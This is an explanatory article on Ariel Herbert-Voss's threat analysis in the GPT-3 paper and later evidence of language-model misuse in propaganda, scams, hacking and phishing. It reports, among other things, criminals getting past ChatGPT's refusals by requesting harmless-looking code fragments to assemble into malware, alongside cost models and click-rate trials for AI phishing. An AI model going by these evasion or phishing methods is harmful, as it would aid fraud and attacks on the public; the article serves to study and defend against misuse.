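# Ariel Herbert-Voss and the Misuse Analysis in the GPT-3 Paper

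## What did Ariel Herbert-Voss contribute to the GPT-3 paper?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write text itself. OpenAI built it and introduced it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The largest comparable model before it had 17 billion.

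Researchers usually made a language model good at a particular task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of examples or more. Besides studying model size, Brown and colleagues tested few-shot prompting, in which the user puts typically 10 to 100 examples of the wanted output into the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. For example, a user who wants a French translation enters some English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence alone, and GPT-3 translates it.

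Ariel Herbert-Voss, a security researcher at OpenAI, carried out the threat analysis for the GPT-3 paper's short section on misuse. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as distinct from harm that arises by accident or through bias. A model that takes on new tasks as easily as GPT-3 can also take on harmful ones.

### From Harvard to OpenAI and RunSybil

Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, describes how Herbert-Voss, whom the article calls Ari, came to OpenAI. The account is based mostly on Herbert-Voss's recollections. As a teenager in a mostly Mormon community in Utah, Herbert-Voss took to the online hacker scene but backed away once police started arresting friends. Herbert-Voss later did doctoral research at Harvard on making machine learning algorithms more efficient, but dropped out after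 concluding that larger models with more data and computing power would gain powerful new abilities.

GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, came out in February 2019. In Herbert-Voss's recollection, it "changes everything about the economics" of running a cyber campaign. Herbert-Voss sent a couple of hacker demonstrations, which Goldman does not describe, to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked Herbert-Voss to do security research at OpenAI. Herbert-Voss joined in 2019 as the company's first security research hire. Herbert-Voss made the remark about economics seven years later, as the head of a security company that had just raised money, so it is better evidence of how Herbert-Voss now explains joining OpenAI than of what anyone had measured in 2019.

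An undated speaker's biography from the OpenAI years, InfoconDB's *Ariel Herbert-Voss*, gives the job title as senior research scientist and the work as breaking machine learning systems "at the algorithmic level". Herbert-Voss was still a Harvard doctoral student at that point, and had co-founded the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Interest in misuse continued after the GPT-3 paper. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, list Herbert-Voss among the participants in a workshop they convened in October 2021. (An influence operation is an organised, covert effort to sway opinion, often by spreading disinformation, which means falsehoods that someone spreads on purpose.)

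Herbert-Voss told Goldman that by 2022 it was becoming clear how fast offensive cyber capabilities could develop once powerful language models were widely available, including to malicious people. Herbert-Voss left OpenAI over this and started RunSybil, at first as a research project. Goldman dates the company's founding to 2023 and names Vlad Ionescu, who had led offensive security teams at Meta, as co-founder. RunSybil's AI agents attack a customer's running software as a hired human hacker would, and document the security flaws they find. According to SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026), the agents work through the software's ordinary interfaces, without ever seeing the source code, and look for minor flaws that together open a path to sensitive data.

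### Who did what

The GPT-3 paper has a list of contributions after its conclusion. Six of the 31 authors appear in the list for work on the model's effects on society.

| Contributor | Credit in the paper | Among the ten who wrote it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel Herbert-Voss | "conducted the threat analysis of malicious use" | No |
| Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell | "conducted the human evaluations of the model" | Yes, both |
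| Sandhini Agarwal | "conducted the fairness and representation analysis" | Yes |
| Gretchen Krueger | "edited and red-teamed the policy sections of the paper" | No |
| Jack Clark | led the analysis of ethical impacts and advised the other five | Yes |

Red-teaming a text means attacking its arguments as an opponent would, to find the weak ones. Sastry and Askell conducted the human evaluations, which tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. This was the paper's best-known experiment on misuse, and Clark led that side of the research.

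The list of writers is a separate entry: Dario Amodei, Alec Radford, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Nick Ryder, Jared Kaplan, Agarwal, Askell, Sastry and Clark. It does not assign sections to people, so it doesn't show who wrote the threat analysis or how much Krueger's editing changed the wording. Where the misuse section says "we assess" or "we suspect", the judgement belongs to the authors jointly, and it would be a mistake to quote the sentence as Herbert-Voss's own. Herbert-Voss contributed the research behind the section. This presumably included the monitoring of online forums and the talks with professional threat analysts that the section relies on, though the credit line does not list them.

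### The GPT-2 report of 2019

Herbert-Voss had also worked on a precedent for the GPT-3 analysis. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explained how OpenAI had released GPT-2 and what it had learned about misuse in the process. Herbert-Voss, with a Harvard affiliation, is fifth of the fifteen authors, who are listed in descending order of contribution.

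OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, one at a time: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. It held back the larger models for fear that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. This staged release gave OpenAI time to study each model before deciding about the next, and gave everyone else time to get used to machine-written text. It could only postpone the risks, since OpenAI had described the model publicly and a determined group could build its own, as students at Brown University did before publishing theirs.

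OpenAI still restricts models it is concerned about, but it can now do so by choosing which customers get access. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

For the misuse part of the 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues sorted threat actors, the people or groups that might carry out a harmful act, into three tiers by skill and resources:

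1. People with little skill and few resources, who may have an ideological motive or may simply be curious.
2. People with moderate programming skills, able and willing to build a malicious product such as a tool for web spam.
3. Advanced persistent threats, or APTs: highly skilled, well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as those that a state sponsors.

Each tier calls for a different kind of evidence. People in the lower two often organise where researchers can read their discussions, so the team monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, treating public talk as an early sign of private development. APTs leave much less public discussion to read. OpenAI admitted that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and instead supported outside researchers, including a centre on terrorism and extremism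 at the Middlebury Institute and a group at Cornell University.

The team found people discussing misuse on the forums, but almost no sign that they did more than talk. The discussion had declined by mid-May 2019. Participants showed little technical understanding of machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement. Some had suggested using the model for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files), but the team saw no one writing code or documentation for it. By the time of the full release, the team had concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

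The report limited this finding to public forums. It warned that sophisticated criminals or states might be working out of sight, and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. It also said that an easy public interface for producing synthetic text in bulk could overturn its conclusion, because people with no skill could then do what the report had found them unable to do. There was a reason to build one, since it was still hard to get convincing template messages from GPT-2 consistently without human supervision. The report called this a substantial threat and said its timing was hard to predict.

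### What Section 6.1 contains

A year later, the GPT-3 paper adopted this classification of actors, citing the 2019 report. Its misuse analysis is Section 6.1, the first part of a chapter on broader impacts that also covers bias and, briefly, energy use. Brown and colleagues explain that they focus on harms to encourage work on them, not because they believe the harms necessarily outweigh the benefits.

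"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes misuse as hard to foresee because it often involves using a model in a setting or for a purpose that its makers never intended. The paper therefore borrows the usual steps of security risk assessment: identify the threats and their potential impacts, assess how likely they are, and determine risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. Under this approach, a common minor harm and a rare disaster may deserve the same attention. The misuse section then discusses the possible applications, the actors, and the incentives that act on them.

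Any socially harmful activity that depends on producing text is a candidate for the first. The paper lists six examples:

- misinformation
- spam
- phishing
- abuse of legal and governmental processes
- fraudulent academic essays
- pretexting, the part of social engineering in which someone invents a false story or identity to get information out of a victim

The paper does not elaborate on any of these misuses. Abuse of legal and governmental processes, for example, might include flooding a public consultation with invented letters. Brown and colleagues group the misuses together because many of them need a person to write passable prose. A model that writes well could remove that need, which is why they call GPT-3's ability to produce several paragraphs that readers struggle to recognise as synthetic "a concerning milestone".

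All six examples consist of prose that deceives or wears down a human reader. The list doesn't mention writing malicious software or finding flaws in other people's programs, even though the same chapter opens with the benefits of language models and names code completion first. Judging by Goldman's account, by 2022 Herbert-Voss was most concerned about attacks on software. It is impossible to tell from the paper whether such attacks came up in the threat analysis and were dropped from the published version, or seemed too remote in 2020.

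The second factor, the actors, gets one paragraph on people of low and moderate skill, whose threat the authors judged "not immediate", and another on APTs, for which they relied on outside analysts. The third factor has no section of its own in the 2019 report. Brown and colleagues ask what would lead a group to add a language model to its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the working methods it relies on, and they point to cost and ease of use. That is close to the economics Herbert-Voss remembers seeing in GPT-2, but it would be rash to attribute the passage to Herbert-Voss on that basis, because Solaiman and colleagues recall that OpenAI had raised the prospect of cheaper disinformation campaigns in its first post on GPT-2, before Herbert-Voss had sent anyone a demonstration.

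All of this takes fewer than 700 words, about one page in a paper whose main text runs to some forty. The brevity shows most in the risk framework, which the section introduces but leaves largely unused. It gives no probability for any of the six applications and no estimate of the damage each might do, so a reader cannot combine likelihood with impact or rank essay fraud against phishing. It does say that better text raises the potential for misuse and that more reliable output could bring in less skilled actors, but it gives no dates for these changes. The closest it comes is a stated suspicion that researchers will "eventually" develop models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more.

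## Who did the paper expect to misuse language models, and who did?

Brown and colleagues did not expect petty criminals or states to misuse language models much in the near term. As in the 2019 report, assessing each group required a different kind of evidence.

To assess the threat from people of low and moderate skill, the authors monitored forums and chat groups whose members often discuss misinformation tactics, malware distribution and computer fraud. They found plenty of talk about misuse after GPT-2's release in early 2019, fewer experiments with a model, and no successful deployments. The talk tended to follow press coverage. They concluded that this threat was "not immediate", though significant improvements in reliability could change that.

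The researchers consulted professional threat analysts about advanced persistent threats (APTs). Since GPT-2's release, there had been no discernible change in the operations that stood to gain from language models. The assessment was that these groups might not find language models worth a significant investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they produced significantly better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling what they wrote about were at a very early stage.

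### How much the evidence could show

All of these observations predate public access to GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), outside developers and researchers first got access to the company's models in June 2020, a month after the paper came out, so the forum members had presumably never tried GPT-3. Applying the conclusion to GPT-3 requires assuming that it would not be much more useful to a criminal than GPT-2 had been. But most of the paper argues that GPT-3 is a large improvement on its predecessors. The paper partly acknowledges this in its caveat about reliability.

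Forum monitoring is also better at finding people who build tools than people who only use them. Someone writing a spam program may ask for help with the code or advertise the result, but someone who pastes a model's text into a fraudulent email has nothing to post about, and anyone with a method that works has a reason to keep it private. The link with press coverage is also ambiguous. Perhaps the interest was shallow and would fade, or perhaps people were willing to try whatever they read about and GPT-2 disappointed them, in which case a better model with more press would bring them back.

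Seeing no sign that APTs use language models is weak evidence that they don't. In a made-up example, an analyst starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain state-backed group uses them. If outsiders would notice such use four times in five, seeing nothing cuts the chance to about 2%. If they would notice it only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 8%. Even one in five may be too high, since a propaganda post from a good model looks much like one written by a clerk, and the main change is in how much the operation spends on wages. The argument about costs and benefits is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. It also implies that its reasons would no longer hold once models wrote clearly better text and users could control it.

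Outsiders cannot check any of this because Brown and colleagues did not name the analysts, their employers or the forums, and published no counts. Naming the forums might have alerted their members, but a monthly count of posts would have revealed little.

### What OpenAI found once it had users

After June 2020, OpenAI could see misuse in the requests people sent to its servers instead of inferring it from forum discussions. By March 2022, it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the risks that it and outside researchers anticipated, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model for writing code. It then encountered spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies, which were less prominent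 in its initial risk assessments.

This was close to a self-assessment, since Agarwal and Krueger, who had both worked on the GPT-3 paper's study of social effects, were among the authors, and Clark and Sastry gave feedback. The assessment also described how OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk.

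Hundreds of actors in under two years is hard to reconcile with the forecast of "not immediate". But OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the total may include many people who broke a usage rule without doing much harm, so it doesn't clearly refute the forecast. The number is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind it. The authors had watched people on the forums fail to deploy anything, but a hosted model meant that such people no longer had to build much, as Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019.

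### Criminals with staff and departments

In February 2024, OpenAI began regularly publishing reports on the threat actors it bans. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One was a group of accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals who wanted help with malware. ChatGPT refused their direct requests, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Some of their questions required deep technical knowledge and others were routine, so it is not obvious which of the GPT-3 paper's tiers the group belongs in.

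The scam operations are even harder to classify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements. Anyone who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, then human workers who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and finally a "mentor" who pressed for increasingly large payments. In isolated cases, users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The network had a lead generation department and a reception team, and its Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with their Indonesian-speaking staff.

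OpenAI thinks this network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Such a business has plenty of staff and money but little technical skill, so it is hard to place on a scale that ranks actors by skill and resources together. Its members were also unlikely to ask on a forum how to run a language model. A second Cambodian operation posed as law firms offering to recover money lost to fraud, and it used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its victims.

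### State-backed groups

Nobody has published good evidence of what APTs did with language models in 2020 and 2021, so the paper's forecast may have been right for a year or two. By 2025 it was no longer accurate. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, quotes OpenAI's finding that four of the ten cases in its June 2025 report probably came from China.

In October 2025 OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts whose targets and methods were consistent with work for Chinese intelligence. The users targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to debug their tools. OpenAI judged their programming "technically competent but unsophisticated", and the users left implausible contact details in their email signatures. Users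 of Korean-language accounts drafted phishing messages and worked on malware, and their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI could not independently determine who ran the Korean-language accounts.

OpenAI described the largest operation in its February 2026 report. It said a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The status reports also described a much wider effort to silence critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI saw these documents only because the user wanted help editing them, and the threat analysts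 of 2020 had no such access to an operation's internal documents.

That case also shows a limit of all company reporting, since each company sees only its own users. A refused or banned user can switch to another model, and a careful state agency can run one privately without appearing in any company's logs. The published cases therefore probably over-represent people who were careless or did not mind losing an account. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of activity across seven areas of harm. Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases and "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

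### How far the influence operations reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign has spread. Category 4 means it has reached mainstream media. The table covers five operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark". Two news reports give details of the last two operations: Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

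| Operation | Likely origin | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", about a Russian alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites; low Category 4 | OpenAI |
| "No Bell", against the US and its allies in Africa | Russia | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites by an expert who apparently does not exist; low Category 4 | OpenAI |
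| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank | Russia | Relatively small audiences | OpenAI |
| "Bogus Bylines", seven fake journalists | Iran | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers; little response on social media | Antoniuk |
| "Dark Clark", a front research centre in Latin America | Russia | False claims that drew fact-checks and official denials; Category 5, the first OpenAI has disrupted | Antoniuk; Bot Mutiny |

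The campaigns did best where they got material into real publications, and their social media posts mostly went unread. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues treated writing good text as the bottleneck in many kinds of misuse. A Russian network linked to the Telegram channel Rybar offers a rough test of this. It posted comments that ChatGPT had generated in the same batch, and some drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Nobody assigned the comments to accounts at random, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the other evidence that operators who get their text from a model still have to find readers.

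"Dark Clark" had the widest reach, and its success owed little to machine-written prose. The operators used ChatGPT to produce forged "leaks" and audio scripts, some of which spread online. But they mainly used it to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny. Local employees did much of the front organisation's research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

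### Old methods, then new ones

The same judgement appears in the 2025 material on hacking. OpenAI found that threat actors were fitting AI into the way they already worked, and found no evidence that its models had given them novel offensive capabilities. Many requests fell into what the company calls a "gray zone", because translating a text, changing some code or building a website can be innocent or part of a crime, and it is impossible to tell which from the request alone. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across an account's behaviour. That is reasonable, but the model has often already answered by the time anyone recognises the pattern.

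A finding of "no new capabilities" suits a company that sells access to the model, and it covered only what OpenAI could see up to October 2025. But in September 2026, Google's threat analysts warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). If they are right, that undercuts the tiers, because sorting actors by skill makes sense only while attackers must have that skill themselves.

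Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that by November, threat actors were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to systems of several AI agents that act autonomously. Google has a commercial interest in this claim, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the same shift alongside a security product that runs on its Gemini models. Other evidence of what current models can do comes from Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026), which reports that security researchers working with Claude Opus 5 got into OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours.

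Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 extend beyond hacking and propaganda to surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (Constantin, 2026) connects some of them to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output), involved Anthropic's most powerful classes of model, so the cases are a poor guide to what a malicious user could do with the best systems.

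### Fernick's criticism

The security researcher Fernick (2021) had pointed to the gap in the GPT-3 paper well before these attacks. In *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, published by the security firm NCC Group, she noted that the word "security" appears only once in the GPT-3 paper's 75 pages. Even there, she argued, the paper uses a method from security to study other kinds of threats. She saw this as typical of AI ethics research, in which security is too often "merely an analogy or a footnote".

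Fernick was most interested in exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in someone else's software. She said nobody knew whether a language model could write them, but she took the possibility seriously for three reasons. GPT-3 could turn plain English into working code in several programming languages. Its training data included Wikipedia, whose articles on common types of software flaw often include sample code and descriptions of how attackers use the flaws. It could also combine ideas that were unlikely to have appeared together in its training data. She called her post purely theoretical and proposed a set of benchmark tasks to test whether a model could write an exploit.

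The GPT-3 paper covers security a little more than Fernick suggests. The authors monitored forums where people discuss malware, and they say phishing is popular because it is a cheap way to install malware and steal login credentials. Phishing is a security threat, but the model's part is only to write the message that fools a person, while someone else supplies the malware, so Fernick's objection still holds on the point she cared about most.

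OpenAI also had a reason to think about code in 2020. Fernick recounts that the company started work on Codex after finding, during early work on GPT-3, that the model could write simple Python programs from short descriptions. When OpenAI's researchers assessed Codex in July 2021, they discussed malware and judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to developing it. Fernick complained that they, too, had left out exploits.

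Herbert-Voss came to have a similar concern about AI and hacking, and left OpenAI because of it. As a founder of RunSybil, Herbert-Voss now also has a financial stake in how seriously companies take the kind of attack the 2020 analysis left out.

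## Did language models make disinformation and phishing cheaper and more effective?

The GPT-3 paper left out software exploits. It argued that threat actors choose their methods for cost, scalability and ease of use, and later researchers have tested parts of that argument. Brown and colleagues thought a language model would probably make phishing even cheaper than it already was.

In 2020, language models were too unreliable to produce disinformation or phishing messages without human checking. A model chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a good post one time and nonsense the next. Developers could restrict the model to the most likely words, but that didn't make its output consistent enough. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot whose posts are reliable 99% of the time and incoherent 1% of the time. The bot saves labour, but someone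 still has to read every post to catch the bad ones, which limits how far the operation can grow. Brown and colleagues suspected that researchers would "eventually" solve this problem.

### What the human filter costs

The paper doesn't quantify this, but simple arithmetic shows how much the 1% matters. Suppose writing a post by hand costs *w*, generating a draft with a model costs *g*, and having a person review it costs *r*. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the operator needs 1/*p* drafts on average for each post, so a reviewed machine post costs (*g* + *r*)/*p*. The model saves money when this is less than *w*.

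If writing a post takes five minutes, reviewing a draft takes 30 seconds and generating one costs almost nothing, using the model saves labour once more than 10% of its drafts are usable, because ten reviews take as long as writing one post. At 99%, each usable post takes just over 30 seconds of labour, so someone who could write 96 posts in an eight-hour day can approve about 950. A perfect model would raise that only to 960, so reliability above 99% hardly helps unless the operator stops reviewing.

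Reviewing a draft takes time *r* and has a 1 − *p* chance of preventing a bad post. Skipping the review is worthwhile if a bad post does less damage than *r*/(1 − *p*), which in this example is 50 minutes of labour. At 99.9% reliability, the threshold rises to more than eight hours. An incoherent post does a spammer almost no harm, but it could expose a fake expert whose reputation took years to build. Brown and colleagues' conclusion that a human must filter the output is therefore right for some operations and wrong for others, even at the same error rate.

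### Musser's estimate for influence operations

Specialists disagreed in 2020 about whether language models would save propagandists money. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, quotes the report of a 2020 workshop where some participants thought human labour might still be better value. Musser's cost model has the same structure as the example above and depends mainly on how many times faster a person can review drafts than write posts. Because running a language model costs very little compared with wages, the operator saves money roughly when this speed-up is greater than 1/*p*.

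The example assumed a speed-up of ten, the top of the range Musser considered. At the bottom, a speed-up of two, half the drafts have to be usable for the model to break even. Musser drew 10,000 combinations of values at random and found that the model broke even, on average, when about 25% of its output was usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

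The wages and writing speeds come from press reports about Russian propaganda outfits. One reporter interviewed for a job that required 200 comments per shift. There was no such evidence for the speed-up, so Musser took an estimate from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. That estimate is the weakest input and accounts for most of the uncertainty about the break-even point.

Musser's model also covers only the writing, and running a network of fake accounts can cost more than writing its posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 US election campaign. That is two or three pieces per employee per week, or half an hour of work at Musser's slowest writing speed. The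 two sources may well count different things, but the gap is so wide that the staff probably spent most of their time on something other than writing posts.

The analysts consulted for the GPT-3 paper in 2020 doubted that language models were worth a large investment for state-backed groups. Musser agrees about training a model from scratch, which would be worth the cost only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts, because adapting a free model costs so little. But that low cost also makes it attractive to use a model that someone else has built.

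The other result concerns monitoring by the company that hosts a model. If the only alternative is human writers, the company has to catch at least 4% of misused outputs to drive the propagandist away. Once a nearly as good model can be downloaded for free, the propagandist can switch to it, so even ideal monitoring adds at most about $740,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

Cost may not determine whether propagandists adopt a technology. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology existed, and that AI-generated images became common only once the tools were easy to use. That supports Brown and colleagues' emphasis on ease of use.

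### Propaganda in an experiment

GPT-3 itself was reliable enough to save a propagandist money, at least by an undemanding standard. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six short articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 the main point in a sentence or two and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. Sixteen of the 18 resulting articles made the intended point, and that rate of 89% is well above Musser's break-even range.

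The analysts consulted in 2020 had doubted that users could control a model's content well. But with few-shot prompting, which means including a few examples in the input, most of these articles conveyed the intended message.

In December 2021, Goldstein and colleagues showed the articles to 8,221 American adults and asked whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had not read an article on the subject, 47.4% among those who had read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's version. Discarding the two GPT-3 articles that missed the point raised GPT-3's figure to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. Using better-written inputs and choosing the most persuasive of three outputs on each subject raised it to 52.7%. This last figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same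 survey answers to choose the best outputs and to score them, and some outputs will have come first by luck.

The participants read the text the researchers gave them and answered immediately. Many of the claims were also about subjects on which an American might have had no firm opinion, such as the motives for US attacks in an oil-rich part of Syria. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could replace a propagandist's writer, but much weaker evidence about how that would affect public opinion.

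### A Russian-linked site that adopted GPT-3

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) still described the evidence of malicious use outside the laboratory as largely anecdotal. One of the best field studies since then is *Generative propaganda*, by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), which examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site with links to Russia. They collected the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. One early rewritten article included a line, which the operators had forgotten to remove, naming the model as GPT-3.

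The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its previous level. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline, because the site had slowed in the two months before the switch. They then had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both groups found the site equally credible. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

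Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. The 2.4 is also hard to read as a saving on writing, because the site had hardly been writing anything, and copying an article costs no more than generating one. The model gave the operators text that a search engine could not match to its source, with whatever political slant they wanted. It also let them draw on mainstream and Russian-language outlets, and the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch.

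Most of these articles were probably there to make DC Weekly look respectable. The site's purpose was to lend credibility to more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The language model helped the site look like a working newspaper, but Wack and colleagues' data cannot show how much that contributed to the yacht story's spread.

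### Bots that posted their own error messages

Yang and Menczer found their botnet, a group of automated accounts under common control, by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests. Most accounts that had posted it seemed to belong to people talking about AI, but some kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Those links led the researchers to 1,140 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency, stole other people's selfies and replied to one another. The accounts had an average of 74 followers.

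The accounts' recent posts included 1,205 of these giveaway messages. About four-fifths were the model's refusals to write something harmful, which the bots had posted. The accounts had posted about 150 times each on average, and more than a third of their activity was sharing other people's posts. Very roughly, a little over 1% of what the bots wrote themselves was a giveaway, close to the failure rate in Brown and colleagues' example. The operator had evidently chosen not to use a human reviewer, and those messages were enough for two academics to find the network.

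A program that blocked a few stock phrases would have prevented this at almost no cost, as Yang and Menczer note. The GPT-3 paper assumed that filtering needed a person, but software can catch some kinds of bad output. Operators still fail to filter. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identified machine-written texts in an influence campaign partly from leaked instructions to the model. Researchers find careless operators more easily than careful ones, so we can't infer from these cases how common unreviewed propaganda is or how often it fails.

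By 2025, much smaller models had become consistent enough for sustained campaigns. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested models that can run on ordinary hardware, where no company can monitor them, and found that they kept to an assigned persona across different contexts. The consistency that Brown and colleagues expected "eventually" had therefore arrived within about five years. It might also help defenders recognise the models.

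### Persuading a reader and finding one

More recent experiments have confirmed that machine-written arguments can change people's minds. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of how readily AI models assist state propaganda, cites 2025 work by Hackenburg and others as evidence that AI-generated content can shift attitudes at scale. However, researchers recruit the people in their experiments, so these results don't show that a propagandist could attract an audience of the same size.

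A difference in reach can easily outweigh any gain in persuasiveness. In a hypothetical case, an article that raises agreement by 19 percentage points, as GPT-3's did, would change about 57 minds if 300 people read it. An article that raises agreement by two points would change 2,000 minds if 100,000 people read it. Many of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 were closer to the first case.

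Some people who make propaganda with AI do not aim to deceive. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda*, studied its use in India and Taiwan. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, to reduce legal and reputational risks, and tried to persuade people openly. The clearest gains were in efficiency, as AI helped people work across languages and media and evade human and automated detection. This fits the GPT-3 paper's argument about cost better than its argument about text that readers mistake for human writing.

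### Do people click?

Phishing is easier to measure than propaganda because each recipient either clicks on the link or doesn't. In several trials, researchers have sent harmless imitations to real people. An early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails by GPT-4 with emails written by people using established techniques of persuasion. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) made the comparison in a large organisation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its target. For the largest trial of spear phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a university during its staff training on phishing.

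| Trial | Recipients | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | GPT-4: up to 44%; human-written: up to 79% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | 9,129 | AI emails could match human-written ones |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Ordinary phishing: 12%; human experts: 54%; AI: 54%; AI with human editing: 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 | Generic: 3.9%; personalised by AI: 10.0%; personalised by people: 24.2% |

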